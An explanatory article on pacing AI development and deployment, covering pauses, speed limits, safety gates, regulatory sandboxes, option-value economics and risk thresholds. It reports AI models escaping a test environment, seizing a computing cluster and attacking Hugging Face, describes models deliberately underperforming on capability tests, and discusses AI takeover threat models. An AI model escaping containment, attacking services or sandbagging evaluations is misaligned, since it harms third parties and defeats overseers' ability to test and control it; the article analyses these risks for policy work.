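# Bounded acceleration in AI governance: staged deployment, review intervals and regulatory sandboxes

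## What it means to limit the pace of AI deployment

Bounded acceleration is a label for proposals that would let artificial intelligence (AI) keep advancing, but no faster than set limits allow. The label has no agreed definition, and the proposals differ widely. Some would cap the computing power that companies spend on building better models. Others would require a company to pass a safety test before going further, release a product to a few users before many, or wait some months before putting a new model to certain uses. The AI industry more often uses the word *pacing*, which means deliberately choosing how fast AI development or deployment proceeds, rather than halting it.

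Most of the proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and they apply at different stages of a model's life. Development consists chiefly of training, in which computers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Engineers call the computing power this takes "compute", and they count the arithmetic operations in a training run, called FLOP, as a measure of the model's size and cost. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, before or without public release, for instance to write code for the model's successor. Public release gives outsiders access, either through a service that the company can withdraw or as downloadable weights that it cannot recall.

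A rule that applies only at public release does not cover development or internal deployment, where serious harm can begin. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recounts in a report on pacing how unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Even a very cautious plan for releasing those models to the public would not have prevented the attack.

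### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legislatures usually change the law more slowly than engineers change the technology it governs. Scholars of technology law call this the pacing problem, a term that predates the AI debate. Pacing AI, in the sense given above, is one proposed remedy.

The gap between the speed of development and the speed of government is unusually wide for AI. Ojha's *Dario's Treebeard Problem* summarises a June 2026 essay on this mismatch by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei argues that developers get feedback on how to improve a model within weeks, while democratic institutions deliberate, compromise and consult before they act. Anton Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) adds that passing a bill can take longer than a generation of models lasts. Leicht doubts that regular reporting closes the gap, since a great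 deal could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027.

The lag between regulation and technology can also be a reason to speed up deployment. A writer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites it in arguing that the United States should set up a federal AI sandbox, where firms could test and deploy new products sooner. Proposals for bounded acceleration include both attempts to slow the technology and attempts to make the law adapt faster.

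Even a legislature that acted quickly would face a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can change its course cheaply, but nobody can foresee the harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are plain, businesses, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing highly capable AI, describes a similar choice, in which governments may stifle innovation or lock in badly designed rules if they act early, and may miss their chance if they act late. Earlier technologies took decades to pass from breakthrough to wide use, which left time to find a middle course, but AI capabilities change within months.

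Novelli, Hacker and colleagues observe in *Getting Regulatory Sandboxes Right* that people often treat this "dilemma of control" as zero-sum, so that any gain in safety must reduce innovation. Proposals for bounded acceleration rest on the hope that it is not zero-sum. If a company or regulator limits how widely or quickly a technology is deployed while evidence about it comes in, the evidence may arrive before the technology is too entrenched to change.

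The value of slowing AI deployment depends on what people learn or build in the extra time. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause on AI development, as TIME reported. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense then because models could not yet act as agents, deceive or carry out cyberattacks to any serious degree, so there was little to study. He compares studying those earlier models to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, and he believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, spent on alignment (making models reliably pursue what their developers intend), could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei runs a company that did not stop in 2023, which is a reason to treat his view of that year with some care.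 Judging a delay by how the time is used is still a good test, and it applies to staged deployment, review intervals and regulatory sandboxes.

### Pauses, speed limits, gates and sandboxes

In public argument four different measures tend to run together.

A pause stops an activity entirely for a time. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, includes a simple way to impose one: require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training better models. The group regards this as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training could resume. Leicht thinks a pause would be a blunder because developers would eventually start again, possibly from a worse position.

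A speed limit allows AI development to continue but caps how much progress developers may make in a given period. It doesn't require anyone to show that a particular model is dangerous, but it does require a way to measure progress, which is difficult. The AI Futures Project suggests an index that combines many test results into one number. It concedes that a company might make its models underperform on the tests to move faster, but expects auditors with access to the company's internal work to be able to detect this.

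Under a safety gate, a developer may continue once it has produced evidence that meets a set standard, however long that takes. Regulators usually attach this duty to a threshold, which is a measured level of capability, computing power, risk or scale at which extra obligations begin. A developer that fails to meet the standard has to pause, and *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a scheme based on such pauses. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops certain research and development. Other developers hear of the result and stop related work too, and they all resume only after meeting safety thresholds. Unlike the pause in the 2023 letter, this one has a trigger and a condition for ending it.

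A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial, limited in time and scale, sometimes with some rules relaxed. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced the first in 2016, for financial products, and by the early 2020s more than 70 jurisdictions had adopted the idea, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). Utah runs one for AI. Its agreements specify the number and type of users, the area, the technical safeguards and the rules that the state waives, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA #2*. They last 12 months and can be extended for another 12, and the state can remove a participant at any time. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) notes that participants in the European Union's AI sandboxes remain liable for damage to third parties.

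Pauses, speed limits and gates restrict what developers can do, whereas a sandbox usually lets a firm do something that the law would otherwise forbid or make costly. It therefore limits only the firms that apply to enter. A company that can already sell its model to everyone has no reason to ask for a trial with a few thousand users, so a voluntary sandbox will not slow deployment at the frontier.

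### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

Leicht complains that "pacing" has become popular before anyone has settled what it means, so opponents attack proposals nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that would not follow. He divides the possible measures into safety gates and speed limits, both described above, and input limits, which reduce the resources used to improve AI, above all compute. A compute cap, for instance, limits the share or amount of computing power that a company may spend on developing more capable models. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year. Input limits attract support because officials can measure compute more easily than danger, though Leicht warns that companies could game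 them fairly easily. He thinks a lasting policy would combine all three types in sequence.

He also separates pacing from safety legislation. A government could slow frontier AI development to give network defenders and lawmakers time to react, without telling companies how to make a model safe. It could also set strict safety standards and let any company that met them go as fast as it liked. On this view, even a technology enthusiast might favour pacing, because a government frightened by uncontrolled progress would be more likely to take AI out of private hands.

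Actual proposals can fit more than one of these categories. One option from the AI Futures Project is a fixed waiting period after training during which a company may not use a model for specified purposes. Companies could use a model to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This restricts an input, the labour of AI systems, but it also works like a speed limit, because relying on older models would hold companies back only slightly when progress is slow and severely when it is fast. The group hopes that people who doubt a rapid acceleration is coming will accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect. IFP's version of pacing combines a threshold with a reallocation of inputs. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and encourage any company that crossed the threshold to move resources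 into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. AI might still improve much faster under this proposal than it does today.

Leicht's categories deal with the development of AI, while staged deployment applies the idea of a gate to its use. The developer releases a model to more users, or for more uses, in stages. Before each increase there is a stage gate, where someone has to judge the evidence from the previous stage and decide whether to proceed. Each new stage increases exposure, the amount of use from which harm could arise, which a regulator might count in users, sessions, hours or miles. If each stage also has a minimum length, the developer faces a speed limit as well as a gate. OpenAI went through an improvised version of staged deployment in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had to postpone general access to GPT-5.6 and offer the model in tiers with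 limited access, because officials had found abilities similar to the ones behind earlier restrictions on two Anthropic models.

A sandbox directly caps exposure by limiting users, territory and time. It also includes a gate if the regulator decides at the end whether the product may be released more widely. Other proposals set an evaluation interval, the longest time or amount of progress allowed between two assessments. All the other tools depend on this interval, because a gate gives little protection if the model has changed greatly since its last test.

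### How pacing became a live question in 2026

The signatories of the 2023 letter included well-known figures such as Elon Musk, but not the heads of the leading AI companies. Three years later, leaders of those companies were making a related case. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei cited Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown that frontier models pose a real threat to cybersecurity, as proof that AI had become a matter of national strategy. The attack on Hugging Face came to light in July, and within days employees of several AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

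A letter published on 28 July 2026 had 1,134 signatories that day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The signatories wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research. They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable AI systems, which do the same, until progress outruns anyone's ability to understand or control it. They argued that no company or country would slow down alone, for fear of its rivals. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to back international work on the technical and institutional means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

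Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The signatories were senior, but a count from the first evening, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, put them at only about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI operation, and nearly 10% at Anthropic alone. They also wanted different things. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. The letter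 is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but it gives little support to any particular limit.

In early September the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate without waiting, in a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed within days. He gave two reasons for changing his mind: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would attempt. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He defined pacing as companies taking adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outsiders confirming that they have done so. This does not mean halting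 training.

He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

- Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Bank supervision offers a precedent, and Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
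- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman and Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal to slow the AI race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race. Embedded evaluators would answer part of this objection by letting outsiders check whether a company keeps its promises, but they would not settle who decides what those promises should be.

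The debate has since turned towards legislation. In November, Amodei outlined a law with speed limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and cited a White House accord in support of embedded evaluators. In December, a California senator introduced SB 27, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe in *Analyzing SB 27* as combining a compute cap with a waiting period. Amodei still held that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland (2026) replied in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He argued that the United States should therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

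## Why gradual release can pay when harms are uncertain

Slowing a release leaves people without its benefits in the meantime. Economists have asked since the 1970s when such a delay is worthwhile. In their models, delay is worthwhile when the consequences of a decision are uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse, and information will arrive in time to change it.

### The value of keeping a choice open

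Suppose that releasing a technology to everyone would yield 1 unit of benefit a year for ten years, with a 20% chance of irreversible harm of 60 units. The expected value of release is 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −2, so a planner who had to choose today between release and a permanent ban would ban it. If a year of research, at no cost, would show for certain whether the technology was harmful, the planner would instead wait, lose one year's benefit, and release the technology only if it proved safe. The expected value of waiting is 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. Without the research, the planner's best option is the ban, which has a value of zero, so the information is worth 7.2 units.

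Economists call this gain quasi-option value, or simply option value. Arrow and Fisher introduced it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for decisions such as whether to develop a natural area. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) studied plans to run a Paris ring road through public forests. Both works criticise replacing an uncertain future with its average. A planner who does so will choose the irreversible option too often, even without any particular dislike of risk, because the average leaves out the chance to decide later with better information.

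This argument supports counting the value of waiting, but that value is sometimes too small to justify a delay. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that immediate development can be right if its early benefits are large enough. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, adds that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the uncertainty. It also found few attempts to measure option value. One, on Costa Rican forests, found that option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

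Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. They contrast it with dependent learning, in which only development produces the information, as when an oil company must drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some early development, but Fisher and Hanemann thought it was less common for environmental harms, since biologists can study a forest's plants without clearing the forest. The recent models of AI differ on whether learning is independent or dependent.

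### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend the argument to a technology that every industry could use. In their model, each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it strikes at a random date, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. They assume that the damage is proportional to the technology's capability, reasoning that a more capable tool does more harm when misused.

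In this model, each year without a disaster lowers people's estimate of the probability that one is coming, regardless of how many sectors have switched to the new technology. If μ is that estimate and λ is the yearly rate at which disasters strike when they are coming, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). A planner switches a sector once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage switch first, and adoption typically starts slowly and accelerates.

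Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an initial disaster probability of 20%, an average wait of 20 years before a disaster strikes if one is coming, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. On the best path, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the potential damage also grows faster, and because a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This result depends on the damage being large. In sectors where it would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster progress speeds up adoption.

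These durations are not forecasts for AI. Much of the slowness comes from the assumed 20-year wait, since even after 20 years without a disaster, the planner would still put the chance of one at about 8%. If the wait were one year and everything else stayed the same, the formula would give full adoption after about seven years. The right pace therefore depends heavily on how fast people learn about the risk.

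In the model, firms left alone adopt too fast because they benefit from the extra output but bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform. A single tax on all sectors would slow adoption without correcting the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can always improve on no regulation by letting low-damage sectors adopt freely and barring high-damage ones until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it is a rule for whole industries rather than a supervised trial for a few firms.

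### Learning by using

The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes the assumption that people can learn about a technology's harms without using it. He calls this "lab learning" and instead models learning by doing, with a planner who chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the fraction of full adoption the planner chose, so adopting at a tenth of full scale gives a 10% chance of finding out.

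When adoption is reversible and the planner can learn about harm only by adopting, the planner has a reason to adopt sooner. Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but also does damage of 3 in each if the technology is harmful. The planner gives the second period a weight of 0.9. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below one third. With learning, it is worthwhile up to about 49%, because the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether to continue.

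Irreversibility pulls the other way, since whatever the planner adopts in the first period has to stay. With the same numbers and a 30% probability of harm, a planner who would otherwise have adopted fully starts at about 59% of full scale. At 35%, a planner who would otherwise have refused starts at about 46%. Learning makes the optimist more cautious and the pessimist bolder, and both end up with a partial release. If learning takes place only in the lab, irreversibility can delay adoption but never hastens it, which is Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusion. (The January 2024 draft prints a wrong sign in the threshold for reversible adoption and a faulty formula for partial adoption, but these general results survive the corrections.)

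*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024), an article for general readers, recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Gans's model only partly supports this. In the model, releasing to everyone at once is better when adoption is reversible, because a larger release is proportionally more likely to reveal harm. The case for small experiments therefore also requires either that release is hard to undo or that the first few users provide a disproportionate share of the information about harm. Fisher and Hanemann had already noted that the right amount of early development depends on how quickly additional development stops yielding new information.

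Whether laboratory tests or public use is the better way to learn about a harm probably depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when a product behaves in use as it did in the test, as many drugs and building materials do. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. Generative AI in schools might demotivate students or give them new ways to learn, and a laboratory test cannot easily show which effect will be larger. But the Hugging Face attack revealed a danger without any public release. A sensible policy would use laboratory evidence where it is informative and accept the risks of public use only to learn about the remaining harms.

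### A quota when the developer knows more

Both these models give the decision to a planner who sees all the evidence. In practice the developer usually knows more than the regulator and has reasons to go further than society would like. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) assumes that the developer learns privately as it scales up a technology, and that scaling up is irreversible. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, or how quickly, so the paper looks for the rule that gives the regulator the best result in the worst case.

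One such rule combines a fixed fee with a hard quota. The developer pays once to take part, can then scale up without further charge, and must stop at the quota. Below the quota, the developer is free to respond to bad news. It is always keener to continue than the regulator, so whenever it chooses to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. A tax that rose with scale could lead a developer to abandon a technology to avoid the tax, even when society would benefit from more of it.

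The quota guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the developer is just confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same information, would stop. Suppose the developer gains 1 per unit of scale if the technology is safe and loses 1 if it is harmful, while society's loss from a harmful technology grows with the square of its scale. A developer that is 51% sure the technology is safe will expand as far as the rules allow, so without a quota society's expected loss has no limit. Weak optimism is plausible when the possible harm is a rare disaster, because each month without one makes the developer a little more confident.

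However, the quota will sometimes hold back a technology even when the developer has excellent evidence that it is safe, because the regulator cannot tell whether the developer's optimism is strong or weak. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose letting the quota change, but only as the regulator's own beliefs change. A regulator without the expertise to form such beliefs has no basis for changing the quota.

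Koh and Sanguanmoo's later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), combines the two kinds of learning by letting information come both from scaling up and from waiting. The best worst-case rule is then an adaptive speed limit, under which the regulator sets a ceiling on scale in each period and can raise it as evidence comes in. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, this is also the only such rule that the regulator would never later have reason to abandon. Of all these results, this one most directly supports releasing a product in bounded steps.

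### What a pilot is worth

The technology at the start of this section had an expected value of −2 if released to everyone at once. Suppose the developer first runs a one-year pilot at a tenth of the scale, with a tenth of the benefit and potential harm. If the pilot reveals no harm, the developer releases the technology fully for the remaining nine years. Any harm after full release adds to harm in the pilot.

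The pilot has an expected value of 0.1 − 0.2 × 6 = −1.1. There is an 80% chance that the technology is safe and brings another 9 units after the pilot, which adds 7.2 in expectation. A harmful technology that the pilot fails to detect brings 9 − 60 = −51, so the total depends on how often the pilot misses one.

| Chance that the pilot detects a harmful technology | Pilot year | Safe technology released | Harmful technology released | Expected value |
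|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1.1 | +7.2 | 0 | +6.1 |
| 50% | −1.1 | +7.2 | −5.1 | +1.0 |
| 0% | −1.1 | +7.2 | −10.2 | −4.1 |

A pilot that detects nothing is 2.1 units worse than releasing the technology at once, because it delays most of the benefit for a year and adds its own harm to whatever follows. Gradual release is better only if people learn from the pilot and act on what they learn. In this example, the pilot has to detect a harmful technology at least 40% of the time to be better than a ban. A planner who knew that the pilot was uninformative would not go on to full release, and would lose only the 1.1 units from the pilot itself.

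The example also shows how Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman affects policy. If a year of free laboratory research were as informative as the perfect pilot, it would be worth 7.2 units, compared with 6.1 for the pilot, because nobody would be exposed to harm during the research. A pilot is the better choice only if the extra information it provides outweighs that exposure.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) arrives at a policy with the same structure. The regulator first chooses between immediate release and a sandbox experiment. After an experiment, it chooses between public release and withdrawal. In the paper's model, this policy achieves the best possible outcome for society. A tax set to reflect the expected harm does not, because developers hold different beliefs about the risks and the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. But if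 commercial pressure makes withdrawal after the experiment impossible, even a perfect test is worth no more than the test in the table's bottom row.

### Where the models break down

None of these models includes a competitor that the regulator cannot reach. If a rival releases the same harmful technology to everyone during the pilot year, the pilot may reveal the danger without preventing it. Competition can also remove a developer's own reasons for caution. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in which, above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Gans notes a milder problem between countries. Each can learn from harms that appear elsewhere, so each has an incentive to let others run the experiments.

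*Harms that appear only at scale.* The pilot example assumes that a tenth of the scale produces a tenth of the harm. But some harms may occur only when there are many users. One example is a market crash caused by many copies of one trading system acting together. The pilot would then do no damage and reveal nothing. People might conclude from the clean result that the technology was safe, and full release afterwards would bring the total to −2.9. Waiting longer at the same scale would not help. A series of larger stages might, if the first signs appear and can be detected while the harm is still limited.

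The 20% in the example is an assumption, and nobody has a reliable probability for the worst AI risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of experts and forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100. Their quota is robust to ignorance about what the developer will learn, but the regulator still needs an initial estimate of the danger to set the quota.

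Better detection can partly make up for not knowing the probability of harm. With a pilot that detects half of harmful technologies, raising that probability from 20% to 25% turns an expected gain of 1.0 into a loss of 1.0. The result is much less sensitive to the probability when the pilot is perfect. A perfect pilot would yield about 0.8 units less than immediate release if the probability were 0.2%, but 8.1 units more if it were 20%. Someone who could not choose between those two estimates would therefore have a good reason to run it.

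Delay can also help by giving people time to make a technology safer, but how productive safety research will be is unknown. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Li Gan (2026) models a frontier AI company that promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit delay to 12 months. In the scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, safety research must cut the final model's risk by a factor of about 57. This takes at least 17 months even if the company devotes all its compute to it. The company can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, though this would not guarantee success.

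Gan also separates the danger of operating a model, which accumulates every month, from the danger of each new step in capability. Moving more slowly spreads the same steps over more months. Unless people use those months to learn or to improve their defences, the danger from each step stays the same and the total danger from operation increases.

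## Setting thresholds by how bad the outcome could be

Choosing the number for a quota or a stage gate means deciding how much harm to tolerate. Aviation regulators have a well-developed method for this. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how often part of an aircraft may fail according to how severe the consequences would be. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for makers of large aircraft, sets no limit on failures that do not affect safety. For the rest, the permitted frequency falls by a factor of 100 with each step up in severity.

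| Severity | Typical effect | Highest permitted frequency, per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

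The figure of one in a billion comes from dividing the accident rate allowed for a whole aircraft among its possible failures. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once in a billion hours.

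In addition to this arithmetic, the FAA requires manufacturers to show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. The agency generally considers a calculation alone too uncertain to prove that a failure is rare enough. When nobody can estimate a probability, as with the many ways an evacuation can go wrong, it requires particular design features or demonstrations instead. Nobody can estimate probabilities for most severe AI risks either, because nobody has the kind of long failure records that engineers use to calculate the reliability of a valve or a circuit.

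### Why severity, scale and permanence tighten the limit

One justification for such a steep scale is that it keeps expected harm constant. Suppose the public will tolerate one death per 10 million flight-hours from a given type of failure. A failure that kills one person may then occur once in 10 million hours, but one that kills 100 people only once in a billion. A government might reduce the permitted frequency even faster than the death toll rises, since the loss of a whole town does more damage than the same number of deaths spread across a country.

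A limit on harm per use also has to tighten as use grows. If an AI service causes a particular harm once in a million sessions, a thousand people using it once a day will see that harm about once in three years. With 100 million daily users, it will happen 100 times a day. Many of these harms may also happen at once, whereas aircraft mostly fail one at a time. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so a new trick for defeating the model's safeguards can work on every copy.

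A permanent harm is more severe because the damage continues. A harm that does one unit of damage a month does 3 units if people reverse it after three months and 240 if it lasts 20 years. To keep expected harm the same, the 20-year harm has to be 80 times less likely. A permanent harm can also rule out the usual remedy of tightening the rules after the first accident. The AI Futures Project wants assessors to estimate the risk of an AI takeover in advance because nobody could correct the rules afterwards.

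### What a threshold can measure

Existing AI rules usually limit the frequency of harm indirectly, through a proxy that is easier to observe. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, advise California's policymakers to judge a proxy by how closely it tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clearly companies can tell whether a rule based on it covers them, and how well it keeps up with the technology. The clearest proxies tend to track risk least well.

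| Threshold | What it measures | Who can check it | How a developer can stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The model's size and, roughly, its ability | Auditors or cloud providers, even before training | Train a small model on a large model's outputs, or spend more compute when the model is in use |
| Money spent | The developer's resources | Accountants | Book costs to another project or supplier |
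| Tested capability | What the model can do in tests | Evaluators with good access to the model | Test it half-heartedly, or train it to underperform |
| Estimated risk | The chance and size of harm | Assessors inside the company | Choose favourable assumptions, or put pressure on assessors |
| Number of users | Exposure | The developer, and auditors of its records | Divide the product, or supply it through other firms |
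| Type of use | What a mistake would affect | Regulators and customers | Describe the product's purpose narrowly |

The European Union's AI Act uses compute as a trigger, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Compute has the great advantage that a developer knows before training whether the rule will apply. Weil and colleagues recommend compute as an initial filter, followed by capability tests for models above the threshold.

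A fixed compute threshold can soon become too high, because developers learn to do more with the same computing power. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁵ FLOP model after two years with about a ninth of the compute, well below the EU's threshold. A threshold can also become too low if experience shows that models just above it pose little danger. Weil and colleagues suggest exempting a model that has been in use for months without materially increasing the risk in question.

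Spending thresholds mainly protect small companies. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and also exceeded a compute threshold. As computers become cheaper, however, the same sum buys a more capable model. User numbers measure exposure better, and the Digital Services Act imposes its strictest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. But a model can be dangerous before it has any outside users, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

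A threshold based on type of use comes closest to the FAA's severity classes, because it depends on what would happen if the system made a mistake. The AI Act treats certain uses as high-risk in fields such as hiring, education, credit, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. It exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, so a company has an incentive to describe its product that way. This approach works less well for a general-purpose model, which the same customer may use to write a birthday poem and to screen job applicants.

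Capability tests measure danger more directly, but both the developer and the model can distort the results. Researchers have found that some frontier models can deliberately underperform when they recognise a test. For severe risks, it therefore makes sense to use compute to decide which models need testing, capability tests to decide which safeguards they need, and a risk estimate to decide whether those safeguards are enough.

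### A limit of 1% a month

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested something close to an aviation standard for AI, in which the US government could limit each company's estimated risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Embedded evaluators would each estimate the risk for a coming period, and the government would average their estimates, giving each evaluator the same weight at every company. The group's illustrative limit is roughly 1% per company per month.

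This figure, like the FAA's, comes from dividing up a total. The group imagines that development at full speed would take 18 months to go from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. In this scenario, unregulated development during those months would carry a 75% chance of takeover. Regulation might reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

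Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months. If each company-month carries the same independent risk *r* of a takeover, the chance of avoiding one is (1 − *r*)⁵⁴. For a total risk of 40%, that chance is 0.6, so *r* is about 0.94%, or roughly 1%. A total risk of 75% corresponds to about 2.5% per company-month, so the limit would remove more than half of the monthly risk.

The answer changes considerably with the assumptions, as the same formula shows.

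| Assumption | Monthly limit that keeps total risk at 40% | Total risk if each company runs at 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies, 18 months | 0.94% | 42% |
| Five companies, 18 months | 0.57% | 60% |
| Three companies, 30 months | 0.57% | 60% |
| Assessors detect only half the true risk | 0.47% | 66% |
| All three companies would fail together or not at all | 2.8% | 17% |

Several of these variations are plausible. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, counts roughly five frontier developers. The 18-month estimate assumes development at full speed, but the limit is meant to slow development down. The AI Futures Project thinks China would need a year to catch up with a halted United States. If regulation added that year, the period would last 30 months, and each company could obey the 1% limit every month while the total risk rose to 60%. Limiting each company's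 cumulative risk to about 16% for the whole period would avoid this problem, though the government would have to define when the period ended. The group expects risk to be lower early in the period than later, and would set the maximum for any single month above the average.

The meaning of the 40% is a more basic problem. Aviation regulators base their limit on an accident rate they consider acceptable, whereas the AI Futures Project bases its limit on what it thinks the United States could achieve alone while China did not regulate adequately. The group would tighten the limit if China regulated too and relax it if China sped up. A 1% risk spread over the hours in a month is about 14,000 times the FAA's hourly limit for a single catastrophic failure, and about 140 times the goal for all of an aircraft's systems combined. The possible outcome is also far worse than a plane crash, and the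 group concedes that its threshold is in one sense "enormously high".

Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. A definition based on a late event, such as a billion deaths, might apply only after governments could no longer intervene. The group prefers earlier signs, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's data centre, but admits that these are vague and harder to agree on. The risk report that the group cites as a precedent contains no numerical estimates, so existing outside assessments offer little to build on.

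A risk limit has one large advantage over a compute cap because it rewards companies for reducing danger in any way they can. A company could stay within the limit by monitoring its models more closely, or by choosing algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer. But the 1% figure is currently too fragile to serve as a legal limit. It is more useful for making regulators and companies state how long they assume the dangerous period will last and how much risk they will accept.

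### Two thresholds reached in 2026

Frontier companies have written thresholds into their own safety policies, and two of them reported reaching important ones in the second half of 2026.

Anthropic's threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, meaning two years' worth of progress in one year. Automation must plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

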